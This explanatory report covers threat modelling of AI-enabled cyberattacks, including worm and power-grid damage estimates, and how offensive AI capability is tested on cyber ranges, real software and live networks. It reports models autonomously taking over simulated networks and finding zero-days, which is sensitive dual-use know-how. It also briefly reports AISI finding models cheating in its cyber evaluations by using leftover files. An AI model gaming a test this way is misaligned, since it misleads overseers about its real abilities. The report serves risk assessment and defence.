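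Halstead and Righetti estimated that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. With modest changes to the code, either attack might have cost around $100 billion in the worst case. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. Russia designed NotPetya to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still did severe harm elsewhere.

To estimate what AI could add, they used RAND's scale to sort attackers by the most demanding operation each could carry out. The attacker counts come from their own small survey.

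| Level | Resources for one operation | Estimated number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
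| OC5 | 1,000 people with exceptional expertise, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

They then imagined a study which found that AI enabled a quarter of OC2 hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assumed that the model had open weights and no safeguards. For each level of attacker, they multiplied the probability of being able to launch a worm by the probability that at least one attacker at that level would be willing to. Calling the results p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

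1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected yearly damage from an attack is the chance that it happens in a given year multiplied by the damage it would cause. If an attack had a 20 per cent chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year. AI's contribution is the difference between the expected damage with and without the new ability.

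By this calculation, the new ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the risk directly. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

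The method treats everyone at a given level as equally capable, which can greatly understate the risk. Taken literally, if a quarter of OC2 hackers can launch a worm, the formula puts the chance of an attack from that level at no more than 25 per cent, however many of them want to launch one. But if ten hackers are willing and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of being able, the chance that at least one can do it is 94 per cent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledged that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. The formula also leaves out what defenders could do with the same AI, which makes its estimate of the risk too high.

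The survey also had few respondents. Thirteen superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight experts answered in the summer of 2025, and only four experts answered the second round that winter. Respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be and how capable the middle levels of attacker are. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

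They still concluded that AI companies have good reason to test for this one ability and to consider precautions if it appears. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look conservative, because the forecasts came before Claude Mythos Preview. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so they did not think AI had met the bar, but they couldn't rule out that such a version would meet it.

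The median respondents thought that safeguards on a closed model and a four-month head start for defenders would each reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but they disagreed about how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough, and AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months suggests that defenders may not get much longer.

### The power grid: many operations at once

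GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* applies the same kind of analysis to a cyberattack on the American grid that causes $100 billion in damage, and reaches a very different answer. GovAI estimated that this much damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

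A rough calculation supports that comparison. In 2015, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. If 200,000 people lost power for six hours, that is 1.2 million person-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is nearly 17 billion person-hours, or 14,000 times as much. Later attacks with the Industroyer malware also caused local blackouts lasting hours, as UC Santa Cruz (2024) reported, and operators could restore the supply by fixing the problem on site.

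GovAI examined two ways to cause the larger blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascade of failures and then keep the power from coming back. Both were limited by operational capacity rather than a single narrow technical bottleneck. Operational capacity here means the attackers' ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets.

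When an attack has many targets, its chance of success depends heavily on how many of them the attackers need. If an attack on one site works 90 per cent of the time and the sites are independent, attackers who need all of 50 sites succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers had to take down only 10 per cent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. With 50 targets and five successes needed, even a 10 per cent chance at each site gives a 57 per cent chance of a blackout. How long the attackers have to hold the sites is also crucial, because a cascade that starts with five generators costs far less than $100 billion if engineers restore the power the next morning.

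Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows that code may be a small part of the cost of physical sabotage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the malware cost millions to tens of millions of dollars to develop. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including human spies and mock centrifuges for testing the attack. AI that wrote the malware for free would have saved a small fraction of the total.

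Suppose somebody releases an open-weight model that is excellent at developing elite exploits but no better than existing tools at anything else. A hacker who wants to launch a worm would then have the hardest part, and because the worm spreads by itself, he would need no extra staff to go from one victim to a million. A group that wants to cut off power to 100 million Americans would have a better way into some computers, but it would still have to understand equipment that may differ from site to site, coordinate its attacks, and keep the power off while thousands of people try to restore it.

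An advance in autonomy might instead help grid attacks more than worms. AI agents that could each run a long operation with little supervision would supply some of the coordination that GovAI identified as the constraint on grid attacks. They would add less to a worm, which already spreads without supervision. So analysts worried about worms should mainly test exploit development, while those worried about the grid should give more attention to long operations and how many an AI system can run at once.

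GovAI did not recommend using the $100 billion grid attack to trigger costly precautions against that specific scenario. AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to carry out the whole attack would probably create more serious risks in other domains. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out, so the effect of making it easier for them is unclear. GovAI thought that grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage were qualitatively easier and might be a more useful warning level. This is a reasonable argument about where to set a threshold, but it does not show that the larger attack is unlikely, and it depends on companies watching for the risks in other domains.

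### What keeps the number of attacks down

Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts from the question of why attackers stop at a particular number of attacks, which the chain, the cost estimates and the worm model don't fully explain. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some type each week, why don't they carry out 2,000? One possible reason is a rate-limiting step, which becomes steeply harder the more often attackers do it. For example, they may run out of firms that are both vulnerable and able to pay. The other possible reason is a response that grows with the number of attacks, such as police action or retaliation. Golden Gate Institute calls this a thermostatic effect, because it works like a thermostat that turns the heating down as a room warms up.

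It concluded that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks if it helps with every rate-limiting step, if there is no important thermostatic effect, and if it doesn't help defenders to the same degree. To see why it must help with every rate-limiting step, suppose the five criminals can break into 20 firms a month but have time to negotiate with only five. If AI lets them break into 100, they will still collect at most five ransoms a month unless AI can negotiate as well.

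Golden Gate Institute's examples include attacks that flood a service with traffic. The simplest kind is limited by the supply of hijacked computers and of profitable, unprotected victims, and AI does little to increase either. A subtler kind imitates real visitors, for instance by filling in forms, so attackers have to tailor it to each website. AI can do that tailoring, so the institute expected more of these attacks. For phishing that leads to a wider break-in, it identified several bottlenecks, including choosing targets, writing the messages, moving between machines and finding the valuable data. GPT-4-level models could write the messages, but the later steps needed AI that could act on its own, probably with special training. That would explain why fluent phishing emails alone didn't produce the rise in crime that many people expected.

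The Golden Gate Institute criticised DeepMind's framework for leaving out work such as money laundering and the balance between attack and defence. The criticism is fair, though the institute's own analysis relies on judgement where DeepMind had incident data and expert cost estimates. The institute's condition about rate-limiting steps is also too strict if read as a requirement, because attackers may get around such a step without AI, by hiring a negotiator or selling their access to another group.

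Retaliation is probably the most important response in the grid scenario. GovAI thought the most capable states would be reluctant to cause a $100 billion blackout outside an active conflict, because the victim might strike back or the conflict might escalate. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes the same reluctance in its scenario of an attack on a large utility. The attacker, at OC4, wants to be able to cut off about a million customers during a future crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses while staying below the level that would make retaliation certain. Fear of retaliation may therefore reduce the size of an attack without preventing it, which is another reason to study the $10 billion case.

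This restraint is much weaker for some attackers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure, because they are less accountable or have less fear of retaliation. They lack the capacity today, so AI that gave it to them would add attackers whom the threat of retaliation doesn't hold back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that stealthier attacks would weaken deterrence even against states, since a victim can't easily punish an attacker it can't identify. Skill at staying hidden could therefore matter a great deal, even though it looked like a minor saving in DeepMind's cost figures.

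Thermostatic effects are also limited for worms. Police and defenders have time to respond to a steady rise in phishing, but a worm can do billions of dollars of damage before anyone has decided how to respond. Even a response that would prevent the next worm comes too late to reduce the damage from the first. A major worm might prompt companies to improve their security, or it might inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti estimated only the damage from the first attack, partly because they couldn't model what would follow.

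## Testing what AI systems can do

Once analysts know which step limits an attack, they need to test whether AI can do it. For the five criminals, that step was gaining administrator control of the engineering firm's network. A short puzzle could test one of the skills involved, and a simulated network could test the whole step. Testers would need a trial with human participants to learn how much the AI helps the criminals.

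| Type of test | What goes in | What testers score | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A model, some tools and a small system with a flaw in it | Whether the model finds the hidden data | Whether AI has a skill that one attack step needs |
| Time horizon | A model's results on many tasks, and the time people need for each | The task length at which the model succeeds at a set rate | How much skilled work an attacker could hand over |
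| Cyber range | A model, an objective and a simulated network | Steps completed, full takeovers, time and cost | Whether AI can carry out many steps in a row against given defences |
| Real software or a live network | A model and a product or network in actual use | Confirmed flaws, false reports and cost | Whether the skill carries over to real targets |
| Trial with people | Similar people with and without AI | The difference in success or speed | Uplift for one type of attacker |

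### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most capture-the-flag tasks contain a deliberate flaw, and the model can reach the hidden data only by exploiting it. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run many tasks several times each. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at that level.

A model's success rate on expert-level puzzles should not be used as its chance of success at each step of a longer attack. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three in ten runs. If the steps were independent, that would take an average success rate of more than 96 per cent per step, whereas a rate of 73 per cent would mean finishing about one run in 24,000. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and a model on a range can go back and try something else.

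Tests can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack. Puzzles used in tests reveal that there is a flaw to find and roughly where to look, but criminals attacking an engineering firm, for example, would first have to work out which of its computers were worth the effort.

AI systems can match people on short tasks but do worse on longer ones, as an early contest showed. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes the competition, which the training company Hack The Box held in April 2025. The AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. The figures come from the organiser, which was launching a product for testing AI agents, and the models are now old.

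For a threat model, a high score on tasks that resemble the bottleneck is a good reason to build a more realistic test.

### Time horizons

A percentage score on a set of puzzles is hard to relate to an attacker's workload. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation METR, proposed a more intuitive scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated how long skilled people needed for each task, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model may take much more or less time than a person.

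One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 1. It would then complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and about 17 per cent of 20-hour tasks. The same model has a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability and a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

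How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on the scenario. Succeeding half the time is enough while the criminals rehearse on a copy of the firm's design software. On the live network, they would care more about the 80 per cent horizon, or a stricter one.

The doubling trend AISI reported comes from a narrow set of cyber tasks, and applying it to a whole attack requires some large assumptions. The length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Sorting through thousands of stolen files takes a person days but needs little insight, while finding a new flaw may depend on one good idea. The estimate also depends on whose speed the testers assume, since someone who knows a product well will be much faster than someone who doesn't. Measuring a horizon of several days also requires tasks that take that long, which are expensive to write and time.

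Test results also depend on how much computing an AI agent is allowed to use. AISI found that raising this limit changed the agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to improve. A trend that combines tests with low and high limits will therefore reflect differences in those limits as well as the models' progress.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

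On a cyber range, the model has to choose its own next step. The ranges AISI described in July 2026 begin once the attacker has initial access to the network. In the engineering firm example, such a range would leave out the message to the employee and perhaps the stolen password.

The Last Ones was the company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The three full takeovers account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three full takeovers.

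An attacker who completes 18 steps without finishing the attack may have nothing to sell, so the number of steps completed may not reflect the harm done. The average number of steps can also hide a change that matters to a threat model. If the attacker gains control of the whole network only in the last few steps, analysts should look first at how many runs were completed, and use the step count mainly to see where the others stopped.

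AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. An attacker who paid for more tokens could therefore succeed more often than 3 times in 10.

Cooling Tower was AISI's range for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, getting stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the test had hardly measured that ability.

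*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in none. An analyst who had used the April failure to rule out AI attacks on industrial plants would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks.

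The Cooling Tower range is weak evidence about the $100 billion grid attack because it simulates one site with no engineers, which hardly tests the operational capacity that attack requires. It is more relevant to SaferAI's scenario of sabotage at a small infrastructure facility.

### Zero Energy

Both earlier ranges had a planted route to the goal. AISI left one out of Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own route, according to AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

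The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate sections for general business, administration and research, each with its own system of user accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. They had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research section.

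AISI spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two such models solved it the first time AISI used the range.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
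| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. Both successful models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

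Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objected that passing a test and building one are different tasks. A useful comparison would be with the time skilled human attackers need to hack the same network.

AISI listed many limitations of the result, some of which make the attack easier than it would be at a real company and others harder.

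The most important difference for the five criminals is that their commercial account would have safeguards, while the tested model had none. AISI says it switches safeguards off in its cyber tests to measure a model's maximum capability. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The result therefore fits SaferAI's assumption of complete access.

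The defences were also incomplete. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intrusions or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other secrets from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with that feature turned on and the latest updates installed might have blocked some attack routes or slowed the models down.

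AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that faced the outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no login details. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

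For now, the result fits a scenario in which the attackers already have a foothold, perhaps bought from another criminal group. It is much weaker evidence that a model could break into a company from the internet.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations use cloud services to verify users, and they have employees who make mistakes and old systems nobody has removed. Thesis9 observed that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or fetch tools that a real attacker would have.

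The objective was also narrow, since the models only had to gain control of one part of the network. They didn't have to copy the research, stay in the network for months, or damage anything. A state that wanted the company's secrets would still have had to copy them.

AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". It also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the model's result of zero doesn't establish that it lacks the ability.

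Zero Energy supports the claim that someone who has one of the two Astra models without safeguards, and who is already inside a small, unmonitored network, could probably take control of that network for a few hundred dollars, even if it is well designed. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre went further. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. His judgement depends on what his agency knows about the state of those networks, which the range could not measure.

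### Real software and live networks

Testers can avoid the doubts about simulations by using real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests. One of them, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective against software and hardware that people use, with no planted flaws. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so it is not an outside audit.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

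| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but apart from the elite group, the models' results didn't follow the order of difficulty that Irregular expected when it grouped the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Threat modelers therefore shouldn't assume that an AI that fails a medium challenge will also fail a hard one.

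During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in widely used software, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. These are direct evidence that the model can find unknown flaws in real products, but less direct evidence of harm. In one case the model found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past that barrier.

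Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI described Zero Energy as hardened, yet the same model solved it every time. These findings can both be true, because a well-designed network still contains many machines and settings, any of which might have a flaw, while an elite challenge may consist of a single product that its maker has spent years securing. An analyst therefore needs to know what "hardened" meant in each test.

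In tests using long scenarios with several stages, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks, it scored 100 per cent in both simulated network attacks and research on software flaws. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can already find flaws but tend to get caught, GPT-6 Astra may help little with the step that limits them, despite its gains elsewhere.

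The next step in realism is to test on a network that people are using. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), a team led by Stanford University, did this on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to ten professional penetration testers (people whom organisations pay to attack their systems and look for weaknesses), six existing AI agents, and ARTEMIS, a new agent the team had built. ARTEMIS splits the work among several copies of an AI model and checks its findings before submitting them.

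The researchers scored each finding on its technical difficulty and how serious the weakness would be for the organisation. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted eleven reports, of which nine (82 per cent) described genuine vulnerabilities. Existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. This is another sign of how much test results depend on elicitation, since a tester who had tried only the existing agents would have reported that AI was well behind people.

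One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with an estimated $60 an hour for a professional. For an attacker, the more useful figure is the cost of each real weakness found, including the time spent discarding false ones. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. It also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

The study is probably the best evidence from 2025 that AI could find weaknesses in a real network about as well as a good professional. But finding a weakness on one university's network is only part of an attack, and ten people are a small sample of the profession. The participants also had only about ten hours to work, whereas a commercial test often lasts a week or more. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would normally have blocked, so defenders were largely absent even though the network was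 live.

### Trials with people

All the tests described so far measure what the AI does. To measure uplift, researchers would recruit people who resemble the attacker in the scenario and decide at random who gets the AI. If 20 per cent of the people without the AI gain administrator control and 40 per cent of those with it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points for that kind of person on that task.

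Such a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. It is hard to find 160 skilled hackers with several free days, and a trial with 20 could easily miss a doubling in their success rate.

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that Meta ran with 62 volunteers from its own staff. About half were experts in attacking systems, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. They spent an hour on a hacking exercise with ordinary internet access, then an hour on another with help from the Llama 3 405B model. Meta found no statistically significant uplift. Everyone used the AI second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. An hour is also a short time to learn to use a new tool.

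The trial tested Llama 3 405B, a chat assistant from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about a model that can spend 15 hours on an attack by itself. The design is still worth copying with newer models and more time.

Researchers testing current models would also have to decide what role human participants should play. If a model can take over a network alone, a novice who gives it the target's name may get the same result as an expert. The most informative comparison could then be between the AI alone and the AI with an expert, who might stop it from spending hours on an approach that won't work or from setting off an alarm. If the expert adds little, far more people than just experts could carry out the attack.

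### What can make the results misleading

Tests become less useful when models become too good for them. AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and by December the two Astra models differed only in time and cost even on Zero Energy. That range didn't distinguish weaker models well either, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. When every model either always or never solves a range, the results show little about how fast abilities are growing between those two points.

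A model's training data may also contain the answers. People who enter capture-the-flag contests often publish their solutions, and developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. A model that has memorized a solution will score well without having the skill. Unpublished tasks, such as the 50 that Google DeepMind used, reduce this problem. One of Zero Energy's main strengths is that it was new and had no planned solution to memorize. This advantage will weaken if later training data includes detailed accounts of the successful runs.

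Cheating is harder to deal with. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the hidden data by reading a file that the testers left behind by accident, its score overstates its skill. However, hackers also find routes that designers overlooked. A sensible rule would be to ask whether the shortcut could exist at a real target. No engineering firm keeps a file with the answers to a security exercise, but real companies do misconfigure their routers, so the Astra models' use of AISI's mistake is still informative about hacking.

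To apply that rule, testers have to know how the model succeeded, but a run of 73 million tokens is too long for anyone to read. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Without such checks, a success rate could include an unknown number of successes that no attacker could repeat.

The lack of defenders probably affects the results most. Suppose a defender watching the engineering firm's network has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the attack's 32 steps. If those chances are independent, the whole attack goes unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time, or about 3 per cent if the chance per step is 10 per cent. A model that always succeeds on an unwatched range could still fail at most firms with a competent security team.

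Noticing an attack helps stop it only if somebody responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15 hours would overlap with the working day at almost any company. Its fastest run took just over five hours, so it could finish overnight at a company that nobody monitors until morning.

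## What a proof of concept shows and what it leaves open

News about offensive AI often starts with a single success. Suppose researchers copy the engineering firm's network, give an AI agent an ordinary employee's password, and film the agent gaining administrator control. They have shown that the agent can do this at least once, on that copy, with that password and those tools, so nobody can still assume that AI is incapable of this step. But the firm also needs to know whether six further claims are true, and the film doesn't establish any of them.

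| Claim | What the firm would ask | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often would the agent succeed if it tried again? | Many runs under the same conditions, with failures counted |
| Generality | Would it work on our real network, or anyone else's? | Runs on varied targets that nobody built to suit the agent |
| Autonomy | How much did people help? | A record of what people supplied before and during each run |
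| Affordable cost | What would a success cost the criminals? | Full costs, including failed runs, preparation and people's time |
| Success against defenders | Would it work if somebody was watching? | Runs against security staff who respond |
| Use by real attackers | Is anyone doing this? | Evidence from actual attacks |

An agent's reliability in a test doesn't show whether it will work on other networks or whether criminals will adopt it. An agent might compromise a copy of one network every time and fail on any other network. Criminals might also adopt an unreliable tool that needs constant supervision, as long as it saves them money.

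### What a few runs can show about reliability

Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The best single estimate of its success rate is therefore 30 per cent, but luck has a large effect on ten runs. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the top.

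| Result | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 in 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 12 in 12 | 74% to 100% |

A single filmed success is consistent with almost any success rate. Confidence intervals for that rate cover only the chance variation from repeating the same test. A hundred runs on one network give a good estimate for that network but hardly any information about other networks.

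If an agent's true success rate is 30 per cent and its attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. But if the agent always succeeds against 30 per cent of networks and always fails against the rest, retrying would not increase the share of networks it can breach.

Selective reporting can make a poor agent look good without anyone lying. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 10 per cent, 20 teams each run it ten times, and only the team with the best result publishes. The published rate then has a 77 per cent chance of being 30 per cent or higher. The same can happen when one team tries the agent on 20 networks and reports only the best result.

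Dropping failed runs has a similar effect. If three of ten runs succeed and the tester discards five of the failures as technical faults, the success rate rises from 3 in 10 to 3 in 5. Some exclusions are reasonable, and readers can allow for them if the tester reports them. For example, counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy as a failure would change the result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

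### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A genuine success sets a lower bound on what the agent can do under the conditions tested, and later failures don't lower that bound.

A failed test doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do, because the cause may be weak elicitation or safeguards that made the model refuse. Even with perfect elicitation, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 31 per cent. To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers have to show that further effort no longer improves the results, as Wei and colleagues recommended.

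*ZeroDayBench* reports a failure that is easy to read too much into. The paper tested whether agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could find and patch 22 new critical flaws in open-source software, and concluded that the models could not yet do this on their own. Anthropic has made far stronger claims about its newer Mythos Preview. Both claims could be true, because the benchmark tested other models, with particular tools, on a task that included repairing the flaw.

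The lower bound holds only if the success was what it seemed to be. A critic disputed this for a well-known 2024 result.

### GPT-4 and one-day vulnerabilities

Research on AI hacking in early 2024 mostly used practice puzzles. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) instead used 15 published flaws in real software and rebuilt the flawed programs in an isolated environment. They gave an agent using GPT-4 the public description of each flaw, a web browser, search results and a command line, then checked by hand whether it had exploited the flaw.

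Given five attempts at each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) at least once. Single attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Nine other models and two open-source scanning tools exploited none of the flaws, although the scanners could not run on several of them.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them.

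The cost estimate also depends on the description. With it, a run cost $3.52 on average, so at a 40 per cent success rate each success cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. Without the description, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws in 75 runs, five for each flaw. If those runs cost about the same, exploiting that one flaw cost $264.

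In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent might not have worked out the attacks itself. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' official entries. An agent with web search could have looked them up. GPT-4 failed when he gave it only the description of one flaw, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts for ethical reasons and not released their code or the model's outputs, so he couldn't check what the agent had done.

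Rohlf's objection shows that the paper did not establish that GPT-4 could devise an attack from a description. It doesn't show that the agent copied the answers. Proving that would take the run records or a repeat of the test without web search. The five criminals wouldn't care whether the AI had invented an attack or found it online, as long as it worked on the engineering firm's unpatched server. For them, the study supports the limited claim that in 2024 an AI could apply some published attacks cheaply. An attacker who needed an unpublished exploit could conclude very little from it.

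The evidence for autonomy is fairly good within limits, because people supplied the target and the description but the agent then worked alone. The other claims had less support. Generality is doubtful, because the researchers could use only open-source flaws that they managed to reproduce, and flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit. The test also had no defenders and did not involve a real attack.

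*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeated the headline figure of 87 per cent without mentioning the five attempts, and described the failed scanners as commercial when both were open source. Some of the original researchers went on to study the harder problem of exploiting flaws that nobody had described to the agents. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues reported that several agents working together could exploit real flaws of this kind, a task on which single agents had done poorly.

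Rohlf also argued there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a fair reading of the evidence in April 2024. Later results have made it outdated, but his criticism of the experiment still stands.

### Incalmo and the part played by supporting software

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested AI on attacks that had to pass through several machines. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, including one modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The networks contained known weaknesses and had no defenders. An attack counted as successful if it captured at least one important machine or set of data.

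The researchers first let Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 type its own commands, using instructions they wrote with an expert's help. They then gave the same model Incalmo, software that let it choose broad tasks while prewritten code carried them out and tracked what the attack had achieved.

| Set-up | Networks tested | Networks where at least one of five runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, typing its own commands | 40 | 3 |
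| Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 40 | 37 |
| Ten different models with Incalmo | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| The same ten models, Incalmo without the broad tasks | 10 | 0 with every model |

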